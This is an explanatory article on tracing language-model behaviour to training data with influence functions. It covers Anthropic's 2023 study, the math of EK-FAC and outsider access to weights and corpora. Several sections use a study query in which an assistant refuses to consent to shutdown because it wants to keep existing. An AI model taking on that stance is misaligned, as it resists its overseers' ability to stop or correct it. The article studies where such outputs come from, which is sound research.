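# Tracing language models' behaviour to their training data: Anthropic's 2023 findings and the tests outsiders could run

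## What it means to trace behaviour to training data, and what access it needs

Training-data attribution is a field of machine learning that estimates how much individual training texts contributed to a model's output or ability. It matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people can rarely tell from an output alone where it came from. When a chatbot objects to being shut down, for example, it may be echoing science fiction from its training data, or combining many things it has learned in a way that no single text does.

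In August 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the University of Toronto used a method from statistics to study this kind of question in four research models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*). The largest model previously studied with the method had 300 million. They concluded that larger models generalize more abstractly, that influence on an output is spread over many texts, and that a training text loses almost all its influence when its key phrases come in the wrong order. Anthropic released neither the models nor their training data, so other researchers can only look for the same patterns in different models.

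### Pretraining, loss and gradients

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. In pretraining, the long first stage of development, the developer adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts a very large collection of text, the corpus, as well as possible. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter stage that turns the model into an assistant. Anthropic's study covers only pretraining.

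The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token, so the less probable the tokens, the higher the loss.

The gradient of the loss on a text is a list of numbers, one for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a batch of text and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

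### From a counterfactual question to a formula

The natural measure of a text's contribution is how the model's output would change if the developer had left the text out of the training data or added it once more. One could find out by training the model again without the text, which is called leave-one-out retraining. For a large model, this would require a full training run for each text.

Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. They date from 1970s statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning. They estimate how far the best parameters would move if one training text were given a little extra weight, ε, in the average loss that training minimizes.

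Suppose training has reached the lowest point of the average loss. The gradient there is zero. Extra weight on one text adds a pull of ε times that text's gradient, g, so the minimum shifts until the rest of the corpus pulls back equally hard. How hard it pulls back depends on the curvature matrix, H, which describes how sharply the average loss bends upward in each direction of the parameters. For a small shift Δθ the pull from the corpus is HΔθ, so the two balance when HΔθ + εg = 0. This gives

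Δθ = −ε H⁻¹g

The last step is to see what the shift does to the output of interest. Researchers call the prompt and completion under study the query. Let q be the gradient of the loss on the completion, given the prompt. The query's loss then changes by q · Δθ, and the influence of the text, per unit of extra weight, is

influence = q · H⁻¹g

A positive influence means that giving the text more weight makes the completion more probable. Adding one copy of a text to a corpus of N texts corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing one corresponds to ε = −1/N. Because the formula is a straight-line approximation, it gives equal and opposite estimates for the two changes.

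A two-parameter model shows why the curvature matters. Let H be a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 0.5, and let the query gradient be (1, 1). We want to know which of two training texts should get more credit.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Plain dot product, q · g | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient after dividing by curvature, H⁻¹g | (0.5, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Influence, q · H⁻¹g | 0.5 | 2 |

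Text A matters twice as much as text B under the plain dot product, which measures how well the two gradients line up. Dividing by the curvature reverses the order, so that text B matters four times as much as text A. Text A pulls harder, but its parameter barely moves because the rest of the corpus holds it firmly in place, while the parameter text B pulls on is almost free to move. Koh and Liang describe the curvature term as the "resistance" of the other training points.

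The arithmetic is easy with two parameters, but with 52 billion the full curvature matrix would have more than 10²¹ entries, so Anthropic's researchers had to use an approximation called EK-FAC that takes little computation to invert.

### Why the formula does not predict retraining

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions hold for simple models such as logistic regression, where Koh and Liang found that the predicted effects of removing a training example closely matched the actual effects. They don't hold for neural networks, because many parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers usually stop training early.

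Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out to find where the mismatch comes from. They identified five sources, of which three did most of the damage:

- Retraining normally starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a shift away from the finished ones. In a neural network the two can end up in quite different places.
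- To make the curvature matrix invertible, researchers add a constant, λ, to its diagonal. This "damping" penalizes any move away from the finished parameters, a penalty that real retraining does not have.
- Training a half-converged network for longer without one example mostly shows the effect of training for longer.

The remaining two sources, the straight-line approximation itself and errors in solving the curvature equation, were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks tested.

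Bae and colleagues then defined a different target, one that the formula does approximate, and named it the proximal Bregman response function. It is the result of taking the finished parameters, θˢ, and adjusting them to minimize the sum of three terms:

- the average distance between the adjusted model's predictions on the training data and the finished model's predictions;
- ε times the loss on the text in question;
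- λ/2 times the squared distance between the adjusted parameters and θˢ.

The idea is to nudge the finished model towards or away from a single text while keeping everything else about it as steady as possible. The distance in the first term is a Bregman divergence, and for the usual losses, minimizing it amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the true answers. The finished model is therefore already at the minimum when ε is zero, even if the developer stopped training early. The influence formula has the same form, but with G + λI in place of H, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the curvature matrix with no negative curvature, and I is the identity matrix.

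The influence estimates matched the proximal Bregman response function much better than they matched retraining. For a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimates and the measured change in test loss was −0.55 when Bae and colleagues retrained from scratch and 0.22 when they retrained from the finished parameters. Against the response function it was 0.98. That agreement was weaker for some networks, especially on ranking. For LeNet, a convolutional network, the plain correlation was 0.93 but the rank correlation was only 0.52. Ranking matters for attribution because researchers mostly look at the highest-ranked texts. These figures come from small image classifiers, and the one language model in the experiments had two layers.

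The amount of damping can change which text has more influence, as the two-parameter example shows. With λ = 1, the influences become 0.4 for text A and 0.67 for text B. They are equal at λ = 3, and above that text A leads, as it did without the curvature correction. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, which would be 0.225 in the example and would leave text B well ahead.

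A high score means that a little more of this text would push the finished model towards this output. It does not show that the model first learned the behaviour from the text. If the finished model already predicts a text almost perfectly, the text's gradient is near zero, and so is its score, however much the model learned from it early in training. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a large-scale reorganization of what the model has learned. They measured how well their estimates match the proximal Bregman response function, but left open how well that function captures the training process people care about.

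Some later work defends the original question. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that much of the poor match with retraining comes from randomness in training, since the starting parameters and the order of the data differ from run to run. Removing one example only slightly shifts the range of models that training could produce, and retraining a few models is not enough to detect the shift. The researchers describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". They also prove that if training runs long enough, with shrinking steps, and settles in a local minimum, differentiating through the whole run gives the influence formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. This improves on the old assumption of a single minimum. But the experiments use small networks, and a large language model whose developer stops training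 early does not clearly meet the conditions. Grosse co-wrote this paper and the 2022 and 2023 ones, so the theory and the Anthropic study do not come from independent groups.

Others doubt that leave-one-out is the right target. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that removing texts one at a time can miss the combined effect of a group of texts. If a thousand pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. In their tests, they instead retrain small models without whole categories of text.

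### What an outside study needs

To compute influence scores that bear on a model's origins, a researcher needs the model's weights (its parameters), the ability to compute gradients with them, and texts known to come from the training distribution. The researcher also needs such texts to compute the curvature matrix, because it is an average over the training data.

Chat access is not enough, because it provides neither weights nor gradients. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) add that a company can change a chat system without notice, and that outsiders cannot separate the language model from the filters and hidden instructions around it. They say that even downloadable weights are only sometimes enough to explain a model's internal mechanisms, and that some questions also require the data or the training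 code.

Attribution requires access to the training corpus. Anyone with a model's weights can compute a score for any text, whether or not it was in the corpus. Without the corpus, though, the score shows only how the model would respond to training on the text, and the researcher cannot tell whether the model ever saw it. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested ways around missing weights. Scores from a substitute model with the same architecture, trained on the same data, approximated those of the hidden model, but substitutes with a different architecture failed. The paper did not attempt attribution without the training data, because there would be no examples to attribute the output to.

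Public discussion often blurs this distinction by calling any downloadable model "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most publicly released models are better described as open-weight, because their developers don't release the training code or datasets. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases available by August 2026. Of the 27 they classed as open-weight, none met their criteria for replicable data or for access to training code. All 14 that they classed as open-source or reproducible met both. This split is partly a result of their method, because they used the same kind of information to sort the models, and the 41 releases are only a selection. Still, the results show that being able to download a model doesn't mean its training data is available.

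| What outsiders can get | Example | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Commercial chatbots | Observe behaviour |
| Weights, but not the training data | Meta's Llama models | Compute gradients and score any text, without knowing whether it was in the corpus |
| Weights and the training corpus | Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5 | Score the texts that the model was trained on |
| All of this, plus training code and enough computing power | Small models that researchers train themselves | Retrain without chosen texts and compare |

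The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025), a non-profit laboratory, offers Olmo 3 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters and has released the model's whole 5.9-trillion-token training dataset, Dolma 3. All the training datasets for the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) are also available for download.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that someone who has full access to a finished model and its data, but cannot rerun the training, can measure only how sensitive the model is to a text, not what the text contributed. To test attribution methods, they propose training the finished model a little further, with and without the text, and averaging over several runs. On this test, methods without any curvature correction did better at first, then got worse as the further training went on. Influence functions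 were steadier but never as accurate as the simpler methods at their best. The simpler methods' early lead is not very surprising, because a single small training step follows the gradient itself and curvature matters only over many steps. Which attribution method looks best therefore depends partly on the test.

### Reproducing a result and testing a claim

Grosse and colleagues published the method and the full list of queries for Anthropic's study. Outsiders do not have the four models, which Anthropic built for research and which are distinct from those behind Claude. They also lack the training texts, which the paper describes only as 512-token sequences "drawn from the pretraining distribution". Only Anthropic can reproduce the study exactly, because that requires computing the same scores for the same texts on the same weights.

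Others can test the claims on their own models. If the most influential texts become more abstract as models grow, the pattern should appear in other families of models too. Finding it there would be good evidence for the general claim, though it would not show that Anthropic's original measurements were right. Failing to find it would be harder to interpret. That would count against the claim as a general rule about language models, but the cause could also be a different corpus, a different attribution method or a smaller scan, meaning that researchers computed influence for fewer training texts.

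Anthropic's own study involved a step of this kind. Many of its queries were answers from a fine-tuned assistant, but the influence scores came from smaller models that had only been pretrained. Grosse and colleagues write that they are not sure how far their conclusions apply to the full-sized model.

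## How EK-FAC makes influence computable for large models

Grosse and colleagues scored training texts with the damped form of the influence formula:

influence = q · (G + λI)⁻¹g

As before, q and g are the gradients for the query and the training text. For a large model, both the matrix G (the Gauss-Newton Hessian) and the gradients require too much computation to calculate directly.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 11 billion terabytes, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width.

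Searching a whole pretraining corpus means computing g for every text in it. Grosse and colleagues estimate that this would cost as much as pretraining, which in 2023 meant millions of dollars. A simple search would repeat that cost for every query.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" approximates the curvature matrix using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). To reduce the number of gradients computed, it either filters the training texts by keyword or reuses each text's gradient across many queries.

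### The older method: LiSSA

Computing influence takes one vector for each query, v = (G + λI)⁻¹q, and the dot product of v with the gradient of each training text, so the whole inverse of G is never needed. A study usually has a few dozen queries and millions of texts, so doing the slow step, computing v, only once per query saves nearly all the work.

Before EK-FAC, researchers usually computed v with LiSSA, an algorithm that *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016) introduced for generalized linear models and Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks. LiSSA never builds G. It only multiplies G by a vector, which costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and it does this over and over:

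rⱼ = q + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁, starting from r₀ = q

G̃ is an estimate of G from a small batch of data, and α is a step size that must be small enough to keep the sum from diverging. As the steps continue, αrⱼ approaches v.

The two-parameter example, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5 and a query gradient of (1, 1), shows why LiSSA is slow. Without damping, the exact answer is (0.25, 2). With α = 0.2, the first number converges almost immediately because the curvature in that direction is high. The second reaches only 1.37 after ten steps and takes about thirty to pass 1.9. In a real network the curvatures are much further apart, and LiSSA can need thousands of steps. Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

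Stopping early also distorts the answer. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, which mostly affects directions of low curvature.

LiSSA can work for language models. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, showed how to choose its settings from two properties of the matrix G, its largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), both of which one can estimate without building G. For two models with 7 billion parameters, they recommend about 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and their code runs on one machine with four GPUs. But the whole procedure must be repeated for every query, and each step takes longer as the model grows.

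### EK-FAC step by step

EK-FAC replaces G with an approximation that is easy to invert, so that one expensive calculation serves every query.

It relies on a convenient fact about language models. Because their last operation turns scores into probabilities with a softmax function, G equals an average of products of gradients:

G = E[d dᵀ]

The vector d is a "pseudo-gradient". To get one, a researcher runs the model on a training text, samples each next token from the model's predictions instead of using the real one, and computes the gradient for the sampled tokens. Using the real tokens gives a different matrix with less favourable properties. Each entry of G is the average product of the pseudo-gradient's values for two parameters.

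Grosse and colleagues applied the method to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of their models. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, these layers process each token separately and alternate with attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each weight matrix W in an MLP has M × P weights and turns M input numbers, the activations a, into P output numbers, s = Wa.

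The method sets to zero every entry of G that links parameters in different layers. This leaves one square block per layer along the diagonal, and each block can be inverted separately. But the blocks are still huge. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 1.6 × 10¹³ entries.

**Two small matrices for each block.** Let δ be the pseudo-gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. For the weight that connects input i to output j, the pseudo-gradient is aᵢδⱼ. The entry of the block that links this weight to another one is then E[aᵢaₖδⱼδₗ], where k and l are the other weight's input and output. K-FAC, the predecessor of EK-FAC, replaces this with E[aᵢaₖ] × E[δⱼδₗ], as though the activations and the output gradients were independent. For the whole block this gives

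G ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = E[a aᵀ] and S = E[δ δᵀ]

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of A with that entry times the whole of S. A and S are the covariance matrices of the activations and the output gradients, respectively, computed without subtracting the averages. Together they have 17 million entries in the example layer. Because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, only the small matrices A and S need inverting.

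Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced K-FAC, a method for speeding up training, in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*. They call the independence assumption "a major approximation" and do not expect it to hold exactly in any realistic setting, though they found it fairly accurate in practice.

K-FAC can underestimate the curvature for a single weight. Suppose a and δ are both 2 half of the time and both 0 otherwise. The true curvature is E[a²δ²] = 8, but K-FAC gives E[a²] × E[δ²] = 2 × 2 = 4. Influence is calculated by dividing by curvature, so without damping this weight's contribution would be twice as large as it should be.

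**Eigendecomposition.** One can write A as Q_A Λ_A Q_Aᵀ. The columns of Q_A are perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and the diagonal matrix Λ_A lists how strongly A stretches along each of them, the eigenvalues. The same holds for S. Together they give

A ⊗ S = (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)(Λ_A ⊗ Λ_S)(Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ

The layer now has M × P directions. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each one as an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S.

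**Refitting the eigenvalues.** George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed keeping the directions but measuring the curvature along them directly:

Λᵢᵢ = E[((Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀd)ᵢ²]

This means projecting each pseudo-gradient onto direction i, squaring the result and averaging. For the single weight above, this gives the correct value of 8. The method is practical because it adds only as many numbers as the layer has weights. George and colleagues proved that the resulting matrix is always at least as close to the true block as K-FAC's, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. However, they note that a closer matrix does not guarantee a closer inverse, and influence depends on the inverse.

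The refit also helps with a problem specific to text. The gradient for an MLP weight matrix is a sum over the tokens in a text. The curvature would grow in proportion to the number of tokens if their contributions were independent, and with the square of that number if they were identical, a 512-fold difference for a 512-token text. Grosse and colleagues expect real text to fall in between, with grammatical roles closer to the independent case and topics closer to the identical one. They therefore computed A and S as though tokens were independent, but refit the eigenvalues using the full summed pseudo-gradients. This makes the curvature along each direction right on average, even if the directions are not ideal.

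**Damping.** Adding λI to the matrix just adds λ (0.1 times the layer's mean refitted eigenvalue) to each eigenvalue, so the layer's part of v is

v = (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)(Λ + λI)⁻¹(Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀq

EK-FAC rotates the query gradient into the eigenvector directions, divides each coordinate by its curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back. The damping term λ keeps nearly flat directions from dominating, because no coordinate is divided by less than a tenth of the average curvature.

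Fitting A, S, their eigenvectors and Λ takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once per model. Each new query then takes a few matrix multiplications.

### The memory it takes

EK-FAC has to store Q_A, with M² entries, Q_S, with P² entries, and Λ, with M × P. Compared with the layer's M × P weights, the extra memory is

M/P + P/M + 1

| Layer | Weights | Entries in the exact block | Numbers EK-FAC stores | Extra memory, relative to the weights |
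|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1,000, P = 1,000 | 1 million | 10¹² | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 million | 3 times |
| M = 1,000, P = 4,000 | 4 million | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1 + 16 + 4 = 21 million | 5.25 times |

The lopsided shape is the usual one, since transformer MLPs commonly widen their input fourfold and then narrow it again.

This was still too much for the 52-billion-parameter model, so Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two diagonal blocks each and dropped the entries outside them, which halves the memory for those matrices. By the same arithmetic, the overhead of the lopsided layer falls from 5.25 times the weights to about 3.1. They tested this change on their 810-million-parameter model with five queries, and the scores agreed slightly less well with those of full EK-FAC.

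### What the approximations cost in accuracy

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each approximation separately. They used networks that classified 8-by-8-pixel images of digits and were small enough that the exact Hessian could be computed. For each setting, they retrained the network about 5,000 times on random halves of the data and checked how well the influence scores predicted the results.

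More accurate approximations of the Hessian gave more accurate influence scores. The exact Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton Hessian did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton Hessian with one block per layer, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The error in the matrix did not always match the loss in score accuracy. In eight-layer networks trained for 1,000 passes over the data, dropping the links between layers caused 8% of the total matrix error between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, but 47% of the loss in score accuracy. K-FAC's uncorrected eigenvalues, which EK-FAC fixes, caused another 39% of that loss. These shares changed a lot with the length of training.

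The links between layers also mattered more in deeper networks, which might be a problem for language models with dozens of layers. But Hong and colleagues tested no transformers and warn that their ordering may not hold for larger models.

Wang and colleagues, whose team includes Grosse and Bae, reduced the error with an algorithm called ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it with LiSSA-style steps, using the EK-FAC matrix to even out the steep and shallow directions. It took a few hundred steps per query in their experiments. In almost all of their tests, which included the small language model GPT-2, the improved scores predicted the results of retraining better than EK-FAC's did. The largest gain was in an image network, where the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.6 after averaging scores over several trained copies. The gain is probably smaller for language models, because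 EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for the convolutional layers in image networks.

They also found that scores got much worse when they discarded the low-curvature directions. This is a reason to be careful with heavy damping, although damping also changes what the scores measure.

EK-FAC is still used. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), for example, uses the same layer blocks and refitted eigenvalues to estimate the joint effect of groups of training examples.

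### Limiting the search

EK-FAC reduces the computation needed for v, but each training text still needs its own gradient. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to limit this work.

One was to filter the corpus by keyword before computing any gradients. They used TF-IDF, a standard search technique that gives rare words more weight than common ones, in a slightly modified version of the BM25 formula. Each text gets points for the query's tokens that appear in it, and a token that appears in n of the corpus's C texts is worth

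log((C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1)

In a corpus of 10 million texts, a token found in half of them is worth about 0.7 points, and a token found in 1,000 of them is worth about 9.2. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 highest-scoring texts for each query and computed influence only for those.

Filtering by keyword takes little compute, but it biases the results towards texts that share words with the query. A text that makes the same point in other words may never get an influence score. This is a serious problem for a study of abstraction, because the most interesting cases share few words with the query. The filter also makes queries hard to compare, because differences in their influential texts could come from the model or from the keyword search.

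The alternative, query batching, avoids the filter. The gradient of a training text does not depend on the query, so a researcher can compute it once and take its dot product with the v of every query in the study. But each v is as large as the part of the model under study, so only a handful fit in memory. Storing gradients on disk doesn't help, since loading one takes longer than computing it again.

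Grosse and colleagues solved this by compressing each v. Within a layer, v is a P × M matrix, and they replaced it with a rank-32 approximation, the product of a P × 32 matrix and a 32 × M matrix. This takes 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million in the example layer, and it lets hundreds of queries fit in memory together. There is some reason to expect the approximation to work, because before the curvature correction the rank of a query's gradient cannot exceed the number of tokens in the query, which is usually small. That limit no longer holds after the correction, but in tests on the 52-billion-parameter model the compressed scores were almost the same as the full ones.

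Batching makes it possible to search without a filter, but not to search all the training data. To decide how many texts to scan, Grosse and colleagues fitted a curve to the highest influence scores in a sample of 5 million texts. They used the curve to estimate how many random texts they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the keyword filter's top ten. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million in later experiments.

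This is a modest standard, because ten million texts of 512 tokens are about 5 billion tokens, which would be less than 0.1% of a corpus the size of Dolma 3. Matching the keyword filter also doesn't mean finding the most influential texts in the corpus. Grosse and colleagues write that they probably missed some that were more influential than the ones they show.

### Anthropic's validation experiment

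Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function, starting with networks small enough to calculate that function accurately. These were simple networks trained on tables of numerical data and on images of digits and clothing, plus a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs. For each of ten test examples, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples and correlated the estimates with the response function. They then did the same with five queries on their 810-million-parameter language model, where they could only approximate the response function by running many steps of an optimizer.

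The experiment compared EK-FAC, LiSSA and the plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA agreed with the response function better than the dot product did, and EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA. EK-FAC was at least ten times faster than LiSSA over several queries, even counting the time to fit its matrices.

EK-FAC matched LiSSA as people typically ran it, but this doesn't show how close either method came to an exact solution. Grosse and colleagues ran LiSSA for as many steps as there were training examples and tuned its step size only enough to keep it stable. Wang and colleagues later found that LiSSA's accuracy depends heavily on the step size.

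Grosse and colleagues also compared the texts that EK-FAC and the dot product ranked highest, using 100,000 texts and the 810-million-parameter model. One query stated that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index. Of EK-FAC's top 50 texts, 36 contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of the dot product's. For a query in which an assistant objects to being shut down, EK-FAC's top text was about Spartan warriors and shared the phrase "as long as possible" with the query, while the dot product's was a set of instructions for a craft project.

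These comparisons are good evidence for correcting for curvature. They are less useful for judging the most abstract results, because shared words are a sign of success only when one expects the influence to depend on them. The 52-billion-parameter model that produced those results is 64 times larger than the biggest model in the validation, and nobody has checked its scores against the response function.

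### What the calculation leaves out

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP weights and treated the rest of the model as fixed, including the attention layers, the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and the normalization layers. They point out that MLP weights make up most of a transformer's parameters and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there. Still, a text that mainly taught the model where to direct its attention would score too low.

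Even if it included the attention weights, the method would miss how complex circuits form. The Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters, so it cannot represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together. Grosse and colleagues give the example of induction heads, the attention circuits that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

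One advantage of leaving out the links between layers is that a text's influence is the sum of its influence through each layer, so the researchers can see which layers contribute most. They can also split the score among the tokens of the training text, since the text's gradient is a sum over tokens. This split is less precise, because the part of the gradient that belongs to one token also reflects the text around it. And when a word matters because the model had to predict it, the score is assigned to the token before it.

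Grosse and colleagues also used the token scores to filter the final results, because texts whose influence came from a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. To find these texts, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do. They marked texts above two-thirds as spurious and usually left them out of the examples they show. They do not know whether these texts reflect errors in the algorithm or real patterns of influence.

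## What Anthropic found in models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues ran influence functions on four research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million training texts, about 5 billion tokens, then read the texts with the highest positive influence on each query. Roger Grosse said in a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, that they ran the queries in batches of about 50.

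Some queries were sentences to complete, such as "Inflation is often measured using". Many others came from conversations with an early version of Anthropic's assistant, such as ones where it solved a maths problem or played a character. The scores come from the smaller, pretrained models, so Grosse and colleagues say the results show how a response became part of the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning. The scores can't explain why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another.

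### How to read the scores

A score estimates how much the natural logarithm of the whole completion's probability would rise if the training data contained one more copy of the text. One of the top scores on the 52-billion-parameter model was 0.126, which means one more copy would multiply the completion's probability by an estimated e^0.126, or about 1.13.

That is a small change for a long answer. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the log-probability of the whole answer is 100 × ln 0.5, or about −69. A text with a score of 0.126 would move it less than 0.2% of the way to zero, the log-probability of an answer the model is certain to give.

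### From shared words to shared themes

In the study's best-known query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue as long as possible.

On the 810-million-parameter model, all 20 of the most influential texts shared short runs of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was a news article about Israeli politics, arguing that a government without a majority had "no right to continue existing". On the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from *2010*, the sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer Hal seems lonely and asks why the crew has to leave. The second was a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert, with no AI in it. Hal's scene shares some wording with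 the query ("I enjoy working with human beings"), but the desert story shares almost none.

Four more queries show the same pattern:

- **A trade between modules.** A user proposes that the assistant's "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" take turns getting their way. The assistant calls this a terrible idea that would lead to a race to the bottom. The small model's top text was about parody and misinformation and contained the phrase "a race to the bottom". The large model's was about designing a cleaning robot's objectives so that it doesn't cause damage while it explores.
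- **A false prime minister.** A user claims to have a condition that makes true statements read as false, and asks for a false answer to the question of who is prime minister of Canada. The assistant names Justin Bieber, who it says made Nickelback the official government band. The small model's 50 most influential texts all contained keywords from the query, and one was a blog post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination. The large model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles and parodies, including one in which villages on a Scottish island break away from each other and set up borders.
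- **A sum about clips.** Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the assistant works out the total of 72 step by step. For the small model, Grosse and colleagues show a legal document about whether the clips on an elevator cable count as safety devices. For the large one they show an explanation, with worked sums, of why your friends have more friends than you do on average.
- **Binary search.** This is a method for finding a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The query is code for it with the variable names replaced by A, B, C and D, so that the names give no hint of what the code does. The small model's example text repeated the letters A, B and C. The large model's was another binary search, written in a different programming language with normal variable names.

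The trend towards abstraction appeared in queries that call for reasoning, a style or a character, but not in simple factual queries. For the query that completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", the example texts for both the smallest and the largest model contained the answer. Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 texts for such queries often held the necessary information at every model size. This is to be expected, because a text that states a fact usually also uses the same words as the query.

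| Query | Score of the text shown, 810 million parameters | Score of the text shown, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trade between modules | 0.681 (probability × 1.98) | 0.126 (× 1.13) |
| False prime minister | 2.570 (× 13.1) | 0.096 (× 1.10) |
| Sum about clips | 0.411 (× 1.51) | 0.081 (× 1.08) |
| Binary search | 0.149 (× 1.16) | 0.015 (× 1.02) |
| Inflation | 0.122 (× 1.13) | 0.055 (× 1.06) |

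The larger model has lower scores in every pair, probably because the small model gives the assistant's answers a lower probability to begin with, so a text that contains some of the same words can raise it more. The very high scores are also the least trustworthy. The influence formula is a straight-line approximation that works best for small changes, and it is hard to believe that one more blog post about Nickelback would make the Bieber answer 13 times as probable. Comparing the ranking of texts within one model is safer than comparing scores between models.

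The evidence for increasing abstraction comes from people reading lists of texts. The study has no numerical measure of abstraction, and the researchers chose some of the printed examples. For the clips query, they skipped five of the small model's texts because they only repeated tokens such as "add", and they showed the large model's second-ranked text. The large model's top-ranked text was a transcript of someone solving a trigonometry problem. For binary search, they showed the large model's third-ranked text because it was an interesting case. The two texts ranked above it were also code, including a sorting program, but not binary searches. The small model's top 100 for this query also contained real code, though it was less closely related.

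For this reason, the statements about whole lists, such as the 50 texts for the false prime minister, are better evidence than the pairs. Grosse and colleagues also hired crowdworkers through Surge AI to summarize the top few texts for seven queries at each model size and explain how they related to the query. The workers, who knew nothing about the experiment, judged most of the texts relevant. But a text can be relevant just because it shares the query's subject and wording, so these judgments do not show that the connection is abstract. They also do not rule out other explanations of the trend, such as the method working differently at different model sizes.

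### Influence is spread over many texts

If a model produced its answers by stitching together a few passages, those passages would have most of the influence. To test this, Grosse and colleagues examined the 500 highest influence scores for each of eight queries, from a scan of 5 million texts on the 52-billion-parameter model. For most queries, these scores followed a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve.

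In a power law with exponent α, the share of texts in the tail that score above x is

(x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

where x_min is the score at which the tail begins. For the shutdown query, α was 2.28. Of the texts that pass any given threshold in the tail, about 41% also pass one twice as high, and about 5% pass one ten times as high. (The paper prints the exponent of this curve as −α, but its statements about the variance only fit −(α − 1), which is the usual convention.) When α is below 3, as it was for three of the eight queries, the variance of the fitted distribution is infinite. In practice this means that the largest few scores dominate any average of squared scores, however many texts one scans.

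A standard statistical test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries. One was the query about what water is made of, which was also among the three with infinite variance.

Grosse and colleagues also found that, in the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This is far more concentrated than an even spread, but 1% of a 10-million-text scan is still 100,000 texts. The researchers call this share a crude measure because it ignores texts with negative influence. If many small positive and negative scores are noise that would cancel out, the true concentration is higher.

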